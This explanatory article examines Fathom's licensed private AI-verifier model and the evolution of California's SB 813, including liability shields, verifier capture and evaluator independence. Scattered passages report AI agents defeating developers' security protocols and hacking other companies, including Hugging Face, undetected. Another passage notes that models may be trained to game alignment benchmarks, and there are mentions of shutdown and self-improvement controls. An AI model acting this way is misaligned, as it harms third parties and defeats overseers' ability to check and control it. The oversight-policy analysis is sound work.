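# Critics of Andrew Freedman's AI verification model and the replies of its backers

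## What Freedman and Fathom proposed, and how SB 813 changed

Andrew Freedman is the co-founder and chief executive of Fathom, an American nonprofit that wants governments to license private expert bodies to check artificial intelligence systems. Fathom calls such a body an independent verification organization (IVO). Philanthropists fund Fathom. Beneath its repost of Politico's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes*, Fathom states that it takes no donations from corporations, including the companies that build the most advanced AI.

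California's Senate Bill 813 was the first bill based on the idea. Fathom sponsored it (in California, a sponsor is the outside group that proposes a bill and campaigns for it), and State Senator Jerry McNerney carried it. Consumer lawyers, digital-rights and children's groups, and technology trade associations opposed the bill, though often different versions of it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026, but the law lacks most of what the first version contained.

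### How the model works

In Fathom's model, government decides which results it wants from AI systems. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic backer of the bill, named safety, privacy, security and accuracy as desired results in a letter that appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 813* (2026). A public authority then licenses several private bodies, which must each show they can tell whether a system achieves those results. The bodies devise their own tests and compete for clients.

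Companies that build or use AI don't have to work with these bodies. A company that opts in gives one of them access to its systems. If it passes, it receives a certification it can show to customers and some protection in court. The body keeps checking afterwards and can revoke the certification, and the public authority can revoke the body's license.

Competition is the model's obvious weak point, because if companies choose their own checker, a lenient one should win the most business. The model's parts come from two lines of earlier work, each with its own answer to this problem.

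### Regulatory markets and the opt-in version

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who studies how legal systems can govern AI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and at greater length in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argued that legislatures cannot turn an aim such as fairness into technical requirements anywhere near as fast as AI develops. Many governments have looked to industry standards bodies to do this, but Hadfield and Clark thought that was a false hope. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires a business to write its own AI policy, choose its own objectives and keep records of how it meets them, but the business still decides how to measure whether its system is fair.

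Hadfield and Clark also found the arrangement undemocratic, because engineers from the companies that will adopt a standard write most of it. That did little harm with steam boilers, since everyone agrees that they should not explode, but people disagree about when a hiring algorithm discriminates. Hadfield and Clark wanted publicly accountable institutions to settle such questions.

In a regulatory market, government would settle them by setting the required outcome. A private firm that wanted to regulate AI in hiring would have to show, before it received a license, that its methods achieve the government's objective of nondiscrimination, and government would keep auditing it against that objective. Hadfield and Clark therefore argued that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency rather than on how far they achieve public goals, since each must reach the required outcome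 to keep its license. For example, a private regulator of banks might build software that samples transactions automatically. The argument holds only as far as government can measure the outcome, which is easier for fraudulent transactions than for a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

Hadfield and Clark made their market compulsory. Companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator and could choose only which one.

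Dean Ball instead proposed a voluntary scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which he wrote as a fellow at Fathom. He named Hadfield and Clark's paper among his largest sources of inspiration and thanked Freedman, but noted that the views were his own. Under his plan, a government commission licenses private bodies, and developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI may opt in. The private body publishes standards and audits each participating developer against them once a year. In return, the developer receives a safe harbor, a rule that protects a company from some legal liability if it meets a set condition. Ball's safe harbor would cover harm that results when other people misuse a model.

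The plan needed that reward because companies could refuse to join. Ball considered weaker forms of protection and accepted that they might lead some companies to stay out. But he also expected a quasi-official certificate to help developers sell to corporate customers, especially in regulated industries.

Ball proposed a form of collective punishment to discourage companies from choosing lenient verifiers. Suppose that companies A and B both sign up with the most permissive verifier, and B's poorly supervised models cause a major harm. The commission can revoke the verifier's license, and both companies then lose their legal protection. Ball called this a blunt instrument and meant it only for serious misconduct. It also depends on the safe harbor, since a company without legal protection has much less to lose when its verifier loses its license.

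Ball left less for elected government to decide than Hadfield and Clark did. His commission would judge applicants on technical capability and have no broad power to make rules. The private bodies would write the standards. Lawmakers could add measurable targets once data on real incidents had accumulated.

### The backers' case

Fathom and its allies argue that statutes go out of date too fast. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the Assembly that technical requirements in a statute could become obsolete before anyone implements them. In a statement to the Senate that appears in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), Fathom similarly said that expert-led bodies, unlike a static regime, can adjust their oversight as the technology and its risks change. Fathom cited as precedents the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes accounting rules for American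 companies, the cybersecurity frameworks of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the LEED rating for green buildings. Those examples support the claim that experts outside a legislature can keep standards current, but none of them involves licensed checkers competing for the same clients, which is the less tested part of Fathom's model.

The backers also hold that companies should not judge their own work. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow their own plans for managing catastrophic risk. An earlier draft would also have required them to hire an outside auditor every year, but legislators removed that requirement. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reviewed several other bills with audit clauses, including ones on health care AI and companion chatbots, and found that by July 2026 California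 had enacted no independent auditing requirement for AI.

To explain why, the staff cited a letter that the California Chamber of Commerce, the trade association TechNet and two other industry groups had written against a different bill. Those groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures and rules of professional conduct. The staff concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards. That conclusion is close to Fathom's diagnosis, and it drew on the complaints of groups that later opposed SB 813.

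Fathom gathered academic support early. The open letter that Fathom (2025) published on April 17 had 21 signatories, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, and Hadfield. They argued that the pace of AI makes it hard for traditional agencies to regulate, and that a voluntary scheme with tangible benefits would attract developers. They admitted that they disagreed about other AI policies.

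That admission was part of the letter's appeal. A year earlier, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required developers of large models to test them for dangerous capabilities, had split the field. TIME reported in August 2024 that Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Lessig had urged lawmakers to pass it. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, an early and outspoken critic of that bill, signed the letter for SB 813. Politico noted that other signatories had also opposed Wiener's bill or had taken no side. All the signatories endorsed the spring 2025 text, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they think of the law that passed.

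### Four versions of the bill

From one text to the next, legislators kept moving two powers: the power to approve verifiers and the power to write the standards.

| Text | Who approves verifiers | Who writes the standards | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | The Attorney General | The private bodies | Senate Judiciary Committee, 10–0 (April 29, 2025) |
| January 5, 2026 | A new state commission | The private bodies, with the commission reviewing and advising | Senate Appropriations Committee, 5–2 (January 22, 2026); full Senate, 31–7 |
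| June 16, 2026 | A state agency, on the commission's criteria | The commission, in two tiers | Assembly privacy committee hearing (July 1, 2026) |
| Enacted text | The Government Operations Agency | No state body; the agency draws on existing standards | Assembly, 53–4; Senate, 37–0 (August 30, 2026); signature (September 9, 2026) |

In the 2025 text, the private bodies were called multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs) and would consist of independent specialists and leaders from civil society and industry. After a unanimous vote in the Judiciary Committee, the bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee for the rest of the year. The Appropriations Committee estimated that the bill could create significant work for the Department of Justice, which would have had to designate the MROs, and could increase costs for the trial courts.

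The January 2026 text replaced the Attorney General with a California AI Standards and Safety Commission and renamed the private bodies IVOs. To become an IVO, an applicant had to submit a plan, and the commission had to decide whether the plan ensured acceptable mitigation of risk. An IVO could then certify AI models and applications that met its requirements, decertify those that did not, and adopt regulations. Senate staff listed no liability protection for certified companies among the text's provisions. TechNet objected that the framework lacked clear incentives, a problem Ball had predicted for a voluntary scheme with a weak reward. Nine organizations opposed the bill at this stage. Fathom was the only organization on record in support, joined by 21 individuals.

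By June, McNerney was working with Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose AB 1405 would create a state registry of AI auditors, and SB 813 now gave the state the job of writing standards. The commission, now within the Business and Consumer Services Agency, would publish a "minimum compliance standard" for judging whether an AI system meets California law and an "advanced safety standard" for judging whether it substantially exceeds the minimum. IVOs, which the committee's staff described as "effectively super-auditors," would specialize in the advanced standard. Of the four texts, this one came closest to Hadfield and Clark's division of labor, with a public body setting the goal and private experts checking whether systems met it, although companies could still decline to take part.

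The commission had seven seats, and the California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transportation and every other field that uses AI. The governor would fill five of the seats, and Encode, an AI policy group, wanted the Legislature to share in the appointments. McNerney agreed to give one appointment each to the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee.

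Neither change mattered for long, because amendments later that summer removed the commission and both tiers of standards. On the night the bill passed, the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney announced the votes, 53–4 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate, in *Legislature Approves McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

### What the law does

The enacted text, which appears in full in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write application requirements for IVOs, criteria for choosing them, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. But the law sets no deadline for designating the first IVO. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the Legislature. Each IVO will report annually on its standards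 and methods and on any change in its governance or funding relevant to its independence.

Under Section 8898.4, the law does not require anyone to engage an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or operating AI in California. The IVO also has a more modest role than the MRO of 2025. It is an auditor whose expertise in assessing AI risks the state has recognized, but it has no statutory power to certify a system. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, its audit is relevant but not conclusive.

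The law keeps licensing, revocation and free choice of verifier from Fathom's model, but not the public goal, since the agency sets no result that an AI system must achieve. These changes weaken both answers to the problem of lenient verifiers. Hadfield and Clark relied on government to measure verifiers against a required outcome, but the law contains none. Ball relied on the threat that companies would lose their safe harbor, which the law no longer offers. The remaining safeguard is the agency's judgment of each verifier's competence and independence.

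### The executive order and the November report

Nine days after signing the bill, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). He cited revelations that AI agents had defeated their developers' security protocols and hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. He moved the deadline for the IVO rules forward by eight months, to May 1, 2027, and gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to advise on stronger laws. Three of the changes he asked it to consider would require large developers to use IVOs. Developers would have to embed IVOs in their laboratories for periodic audits, submit their safety frameworks and risk assessments to independent verification under standards an IVO judged adequate, and build a "kill switch" for frontier models and have an IVO test it on an ongoing basis.

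The agency's report came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The state would also gain authority to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

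Newsom's office contrasted these proposals with Washington's voluntary approach, but they differ just as much from the voluntary scheme he had signed in September. Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised on the report. The report's combination of public standards and compulsory verification resembles the regulatory market that she and Clark described before Ball made participation optional.

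The recommendations need legislation to take effect. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on it when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

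## Does certification give AI companies immunity?

The first version of SB 813 would have given certified companies near-immunity in court, but the law that passed gives them almost no protection.

### The March 2025 defense

California law normally lets an injured person sue for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. The March 26, 2025, text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025) would have given companies an affirmative defense against such suits. An affirmative defense is a fact that defeats a claim if the defendant proves it, even when the rest of the plaintiff's case stands. The defendant would only have had to show that the AI model or application was certified at the time of the injury by an MRO, the bill's term then for a private verifier. The defense covered claims for personal injury and property damage, except claims of intentional misconduct.

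According to the bill's findings, the lower risk of litigation would encourage investment and also improve safety by promoting "heightened care." The law firm Pillsbury called the clause a "powerful affirmative defense."

Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee called this protection from liability an "immunity shield" in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), their analysis for the April 29 hearing. They considered independent evaluation a strong policy aim and suggested that the trust a certificate earns from customers and government buyers might be enough of a reward. But they objected to removing liability, because liability compensates people who get hurt and gives companies a reason to be careful.

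Their strongest objection was that the defense gave deployers, the businesses that use someone else's AI, a reason not to test certified systems. A deployer that tested and found a danger would have knowledge that a plaintiff could use to show intent. Without testing, it could at most be careless, and the March text would not have held it liable for carelessness.

Staff also thought certified developers would grow complacent and do no more than certification required. The bill partly addressed this. Each MRO had to plan for checking developers' practices after release and for making developers disclose the risks they found. It also had to decertify systems that no longer met its requirements, so a developer that stopped looking for problems could lose its certificate. But the bill gave deployers no such duties, even though they could use the defense as freely as developers.

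The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity, all civil society groups, made a similar case in a joint letter. They imagined an armed AI drone that accidentally shoots down a passenger plane. If a private verifier had certified the system, they wrote, the developer would escape liability as long as it had not intended to shoot down the plane. The developer would be protected even if the Attorney General had already moved to revoke the verifier's designation, or the verifier had begun to decertify the developer, because the certificate only had to be in force at the time of the injury. The groups asked McNerney to remove the shield. If AI could cause so much harm, they argued, lawmakers should require developers to accept regulation, as they do with other dangerous products.

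The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people and so have a stake in preserving such claims, argued that companies did not need the defense. Courts already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards when they decide whether it acted reasonably. A company could therefore argue that it took due care by meeting an MRO's standards, and that argument should fail if the standards were poor. On this view, the defense would make the most difference when a company had met poor standards and least deserved protection.

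### One death under each version of the clause

The committee's staff illustrated the danger with a hypothetical traffic death. A developer gets a self-driving application certified and sells it to a company that runs a fleet of cars. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The bill's text determines what the pedestrian's family would have to prove about each company's conduct.

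| Text | Against the developer | Against the fleet company |
|---|---|---|
| March 26, 2025 | Intentional misconduct | Intentional misconduct |
| May 1, 2025 | Negligence, after overcoming a presumption of reasonable care | Negligence |
| January 5, 2026 | Negligence | Negligence |
| Enacted text | Negligence, with any qualifying audit as evidence | Negligence, with any qualifying audit as evidence |

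Staff concluded that the family could hold neither company liable under the March text. The verifier might lose its designation, but that would not compensate anyone. The bill did not define intentional misconduct, so the family could have argued that sending out cars with known faults qualified. But staff considered intentional misconduct "an extremely high bar," and the law usually treats knowingly risking other people's lives as recklessness rather than intent.

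McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the May 1 text, under which a court would presume that the developer of a certified system had exercised reasonable care unless the plaintiff brought admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption. The presumption protected only developers, so the fleet company in the example would have lost its protection, and its decision to ignore the safety problems would have become the central issue in an ordinary negligence case.

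The developer would have kept only a little protection, because a plaintiff claiming negligence has to prove it whether or not the product is certified. Suppose the family obtained emails in which the developer's engineers discussed the application's failure to recognize pedestrians and decided to ship it anyway. Those emails would support the negligence claim and also overcome the presumption.

The presumption would have mattered more to a family with little evidence. If they knew only that the car had failed to stop for a person in plain view, they might ask a jury to infer carelessness from the crash itself. A presumption of reasonable care could have given the judge grounds to end the case before it reached a jury. A certificate might also have helped the developer settle for less. No court ever applied the clause, so these effects are guesses.

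The change also narrowed the claims that certification could affect. The March defense applied to injury claims generally, while the presumption concerned only whether the developer had taken care. The presumption would not have covered claims that do not depend on carelessness, such as some claims over defective products.

Staff of the California Senate Appropriations Committee still described the amended bill as "a shield against liability." They warned that the presumption could make trials more complex and even encourage people to bring claims they would otherwise have dropped. The first prediction is plausible, since the two sides would have had a certificate to argue about. The second is harder to understand, because the presumption favored defendants.

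Successive versions of the bill on Digital Democracy, CalMatters' database of California legislation, show that the January 5, 2026 text removed the presumption without replacing it. The official analyses can give the opposite impression because the Office of Senate Floor Analyses reprinted the 2025 cost estimate, including its sentence about the presumption, in January 2026 and again in August. Under the January text, the family could have sued both companies for negligence as if the certificate had no special legal status. The companies could still have offered it as evidence that they had been careful, as the consumer lawyers had said.

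The last change came in July 2026, when McNerney accepted amendments in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. One provided that an audit done to a standard published under the bill would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. The enacted version, which GovBuddy reproduces, keeps that phrase but refers to standards "identified" under the law, because the state no longer writes its own.

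In the pedestrian case, the developer could therefore tell the jury that an auditor had examined its work. The family could answer that the audit covered the company's internal controls and showed little about whether the application could recognize a person in the road. The clause also covers audits with bad results, so the family might want to raise one that had found problems. But they could not win only by showing that the developer had missed a standard, because the law does not create liability for that.

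This is close to the position the Consumer Attorneys had said courts could reach without any new law. The clause mainly settles in advance that a judge should not exclude a qualifying audit as irrelevant. This gives a company with a good audit some benefit, but far less than immunity would.

### What the backers meant to offer

Freedman argued that lawsuits alone are a poor way to guide developers. At an event on April 16, 2025, covered by Weslan Hansen for the news site MeriTalk, he described a developer facing a negligence suit years after building a model for autonomous vehicles. A judge and jury would have to reconstruct what the developer did and didn't do ten years earlier, then decide which risks it should have foreseen. Freedman said this was "not a great way to create good industry practices." With certification, a developer would know at the time what extra care it was supposed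 to take.

The problem he described is real, but other industries face it too. A carmaker, for example, can be sued over a design decision made years earlier. The Judiciary Committee's staff made the same objection two weeks later, writing that they saw no clear reason to give AI a different legal standard.

At the same event, Freedman said that certification would "count on the back end in a negligence tort claim" as a sign that a company had met a standard of care. That describes the later versions of SB 813 better than the version then before the Senate, under which certification decided the case.

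The March text also gave broader protection than Freedman had proposed in writing. In an undated paper for Fathom, he proposed an affirmative defense for certified companies, except those whose conduct was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball's safe harbor had the same exceptions and covered only misuse by other people. The bill that Fathom sponsored excluded only intentional misconduct.

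These differences would have affected a lawsuit by the pedestrian's family. Under Freedman's proposal, the fleet company would probably have lost its defense, because it went ahead despite knowing about serious safety problems. The developer would have kept its defense if it had been merely careless. Ball's safe harbor would probably not have helped the developer, because the car failed while doing the job it was sold to do. To be protected, the developer would have had to argue that the fleet company misused the application by deploying it with known faults.

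The narrower proposals meet the objection about reckless companies, but Freedman's still leaves some victims of ordinary carelessness without compensation. The Consumer Attorneys and Freedman agreed that good standards should help a company in court, but disagreed about who should bear the loss when a verifier's standard proves too low. Under an affirmative defense, the injured person bears it. The March text could have softened that result by requiring certified companies to carry insurance or pay into a compensation fund, but it required neither.

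In October 2025, Freedman told Axios that a refined SB 813 would return in 2026 with changes, including to the type of legal protection companies would receive. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), companies would get protection from "certain levels of legal risk" if they met a heightened standard of care in a particular area of risk, such as children's safety. Freedman said certification "doesn't mean there's no risk in the system anymore" but creates "less risk than the industry standard."

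If he was right about the risk, certified products would injure fewer people. That answers the committee's fear that companies would become careless, provided the verifiers set a high standard, but it does not help the people whom certified products still injure. The text that appeared three months later dropped the protection, which avoided the question. Fathom has since said little about liability in its public answers to critics. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* has ten questions, several of them about industry influence, lax certifiers and funding, but none about liability.

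### Which opponents left

Seven organizations opposed SB 813 at the April 2025 hearing. Four of them, the Consumer Attorneys and the three groups behind the joint letter, represented consumers or civil society. The other three were the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. By July 2026, the Assembly committee's list of opponents no longer included the four consumer and civil society groups, only business groups. Several children's and privacy groups, including Children Now, Mothers Against Media Addiction and Oakland Privacy, now supported the bill.

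In January 2026, after the liability shield had been removed, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses still listed all four groups as opponents and added a fifth, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights. This suggests that removing the shield did not win the critics over, although staff may have carried some positions over from the year before. The groups also had other reasons to object. The joint letter had criticized the transfer of public authority to private verifiers, who kept the job of writing the standards until June.

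Their absence does not mean they endorsed the bill. None of the four appears among its supporters, and CalMatters' Digital Democracy still records them as opposed, although its list is undated and may reflect their 2025 letters. By the final votes on August 30, the only opponent on the official list was the Business Software Alliance, a trade association. It objected to the remaining liability clause for almost the opposite reason, arguing that giving audits weight in court might pressure companies into having them.

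### The offer in other states

On its website, Fathom still promises that products that pass verification will gain "a rebuttable presumption of compliance or evidentiary support in litigation." It also says legislators in California, Ohio and Virginia have introduced bills based on its model. TechNet, in its July 2026 letter to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also pointed to Ohio's HB 628 and to a pilot program in Connecticut's SB 5.

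Neither form of protection described on Fathom's website is as strong as the March 2025 defense. Evidentiary support would leave an injured person in much the same position as California's law does. A presumption of compliance could help a company more, especially one accused of breaking a specific legal rule, because the court would start by assuming the company had obeyed that rule. Its value would depend on which rules it covered and how much evidence a plaintiff needed to overcome it.

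## Can private verifiers stay independent and set a high bar?

An audit is useful to a jury or a customer only if the auditor was willing to fail the company that hired it. Critics of SB 813 doubted that private verifiers would be willing to do this. Removing the liability shield did not resolve this doubt, because the company still picks and pays the verifier.

### How competition could lower standards

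The critics feared regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen even if every verifier is honest, because an AI company can approach several verifiers and each earns a fee only if the company chooses it. The company will tend to prefer one that asks for little access, finishes quickly and seldom fails anyone. A strict verifier loses clients until it relaxes its tests or closes, so the verifiers that survive are the lenient ones.

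Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee warned in April 2025 that SB 813 could start such a "race to the bottom." The usual example is the credit rating agencies, which banks paid to grade their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that failed to get the top grade from one agency could go to another, so securities backed by risky mortgages received top grades, and investors relied on those grades until the housing market collapsed. The agencies had a government designation, much as IVOs will. Keller Scholl told this story in the publication Transformer in July 2026, warning that AI audits could create a false sense of safety, and Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) retell it in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

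### Weak points in the 2025 text

The March 2025 text of SB 813 required the Attorney General to consider whether each MRO was independent of the AI industry, but it set no minimum standard for independence and listed no factors to weigh. After designation, each MRO would audit its own board, funding and civil society representation once a year. The Attorney General could not modify an applicant's plan and had to designate at least one MRO. The three civil society groups behind the joint letter against the bill pointed out that the duty to designate seemed to apply even if no applicant was good enough.

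Removing a bad MRO would also have been hard. The Attorney General could revoke a designation if the MRO's plan was "materially" misleading, if the MRO "systematically" failed to follow it, or if a certified system caused "significant" harm. The groups objected that these qualifiers would protect an MRO that misled the state in smaller ways, or whose certified systems kept causing lesser harms. Revocation was the only penalty, so an MRO that had sold lenient certificates for two years would have lost its future business but kept its fees.

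The groups also objected to privatizing public authority over such an important part of the economy. They argued that lawmakers should first define acceptable risk and sufficient independence much more clearly. The objection to privatization holds even if every verifier is honest, because deciding how much danger the public should accept is a political choice, and voters cannot remove a private verifier that chooses badly.

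McNerney agreed to some changes at the April hearing. The Attorney General would write baseline requirements for MRO plans and rules on conflicts of interest, and MROs would have to report on their directors, donors and income from certification. That would have made a verifier's dependence on its clients easier to see, but companies would still have chosen and paid their own verifiers.

### Fathom as a possible verifier

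The committee's staff reported that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become an MRO. Fathom had told them that probably only a handful of organizations had the necessary expertise, and it counted itself among them. The joint letter questioned whether any organization in the United States could meet the requirements, "other than perhaps the sponsor."

Fathom had an interest in how hard it would be to qualify as a verifier and how closely the state would watch verifiers, and it does not appear to have ruled out the role since. This doesn't show that Fathom wrote the bill for its own benefit, and an organization that has worked on a model for years may well be qualified to take part in it. Fathom would probably not be the only candidate, since it now lists auditing organizations, including AVERI and Eticas, among its partners.

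Fathom's refusal of corporate money only partly answers the concern. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, the ban extends to the large technology companies known as FAANG and to foreign entities associated with "countries of concern." But the statement does not name the philanthropists who fund Fathom or mention individual donors who own shares in AI companies. The ban also covers only donations, so if Fathom became an IVO and charged AI companies for audits, it could keep its donor policy and still depend on the industry for income.

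### Leicht's warning about the state

Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, compared MROs to the rating agencies in *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, an article in The Dispatch. He wrote it in July 2025, days after the US Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. Much of his argument would apply even to verifiers that resisted capture.

Leicht's first concern was that enforcement would come too late. Investigators examined the rating agencies in detail, but only after the crash. A private verifier can withhold a certificate, but it cannot stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. The threat of a lawsuit makes most companies careful, but Leicht doubted that it would work on AI developers who believe their next model will change history and make them so rich that a lawsuit hardly matters. He argued that where a model could help someone build a biological weapon,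 even one or two failures could do great harm, so the state must be able to step in beforehand.

He also expected private verification to weaken the state. If private bodies did the checking, officials would have less reason to understand the technology or stay in touch with experts, and would be less ready to act in an emergency. He thought the safe harbor made this worse because it attracted companies only while liability law was unpredictable, so lawmakers who fixed that law would undermine their own scheme.

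The law as enacted has no safe harbor, so the last point no longer applies. The point about timing still does, since an IVO cannot block a release. The effect on the state is harder to predict. The Government Operations Agency must judge verifiers and convene expert working groups, which should teach its staff a good deal, though much less than if they tested AI systems themselves. Leicht did not reject private verification, but he wanted governments to build up their own expertise at the same time. The emergency shutdown power that the agency recommended in November would require that expertise.

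### The backers' replies and the enacted rules

Fathom responds to the fear of capture by saying that government will license only verifiers that are independent of industry and will revoke the license of any that lose their independence. It expects competition to raise standards because companies with good safety practices will gain an advantage. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, government also sets the safety standards that verifiers check against, as Hadfield and Clark had proposed in answer to concerns about lenient verifiers.

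That last reply is the best, but California's law sets no such standards. The threat of losing a license can deter verifiers from being lenient, but only if officials notice leniency before something goes wrong. Officials may also hesitate to revoke a license if, as Fathom estimated in 2025, few organizations can do the work.

Verifiers will compete on quality only if customers can tell a rigorous audit from a lax one. A hospital that buys an AI system may learn only that the system passed. Professional investors had far more money at stake before the 2008 financial crisis, and many still trusted the top credit ratings.

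Certification no longer blocks a negligence suit, so an injured person's lawyer can tell the jury that the audit was superficial. This weaker legal protection gives a company that worries about lawsuits some reason to hire a verifier whose work will stand up to questioning.

The enacted law lets a company pay its IVO at market rates but bars payment that depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a passing grade, but the verifier still wants the company's contract next year. The agency could at least use the annual reports that IVOs must file to spot a verifier that depends on one large client.

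### The Hugging Face investigation

One case suggests that an evaluator can feel pressure from a company even when the company isn't paying it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. They described the terms of their investigation in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

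METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth. The team had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyze and gave much of the work to AI agents, which it said were often unreliable. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news summary on McNerney's website, adds that the model the team used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

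Few small verifiers could pay such a bill themselves. If the company pays it, the verifier depends on the company for tools as well as access. Banning payment tied to results would not prevent this, because the company can give free credits regardless of what the verifier finds.

OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could redact any non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty. METR stated that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. OpenAI cooperated in other ways. It invited the team back twice after the first visit, the second time to provide a fuller set of transcripts after METR had pointed out gaps.

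In a footnote, METR acknowledged that its work relies on good relations with AI companies. It knew that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stood by its substantive conclusions. It deserves credit for the disclosure, which is better evidence of the problem than critics' predictions. METR faced this pressure because OpenAI could choose not to invite it again. Companies have the same choice under SB 813.

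### Who decides what evaluators publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control." OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But on October 13 Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take trade secrets to competitors. That fear is reasonable, but another person told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

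Both companies disputed parts of this account, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said the evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but it kept the right to approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it could not veto METR's reports but could require narrow redactions.

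These terms favor established evaluators. Fathom's model relies on new verifiers entering the market and competing, but under Anthropic's policy a new firm starts with the least freedom to publish criticism. It also has the most to gain from pleasing its first important client.

### A small field with immature tests

Evaluators may also be too close to the companies socially. Kalkar and colleagues report that there are few qualified evaluators and that they overlap heavily with the staff of the leading AI companies. They cite researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups and similar ideas about which AI risks matter. An evaluator with no financial conflict could still overlook a danger because everyone in its social circle overlooks it too.

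Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that other critics had accused some evaluators of close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophes from AI. Both criticisms can be true, since the movement and the companies have long drawn on some of the same people. Rules on money can't fix either problem. An evaluator who owns shares in a company can step aside, but Kalkar and colleagues concede that nobody has a good way to detect or manage conflicts of ideology.

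Even a fully independent verifier needs a valid test. In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety was premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to show whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but training may have taught the models to game them. If she is right, even a strict verifier could certify a dangerous system. Fathom itself calls the field of evaluators young.

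Kalkar and colleagues suggest that an IVO assess one version of a system for one use, such as screening job applicants. The finding would not apply to other uses or later versions. The IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding information.

The Virginia General Assembly asked a legislative commission to study whether to adopt the model, and to evaluate a licensing scheme only if the commission recommended adoption. Kalkar and colleagues quote a study that Alaina Smith, Jasmine McKenzie and Maurice Jones of Virginia State University prepared for the commission. Its survey respondents considered technical expertise the most important condition for credible verification. They saw IVOs as most useful where harm would be severe or hard to reverse, and rated a combination of IVOs and other oversight at least as highly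 as IVOs alone. The study warned that a verifier that saw only what the developer chose to show would be "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them."

The survey measured opinions about IVOs, not how well they perform. It is also not fully independent of Kalkar and colleagues' paper, because two of the paper's four authors organize a project at the university center that produced the survey.

### Pooled funding

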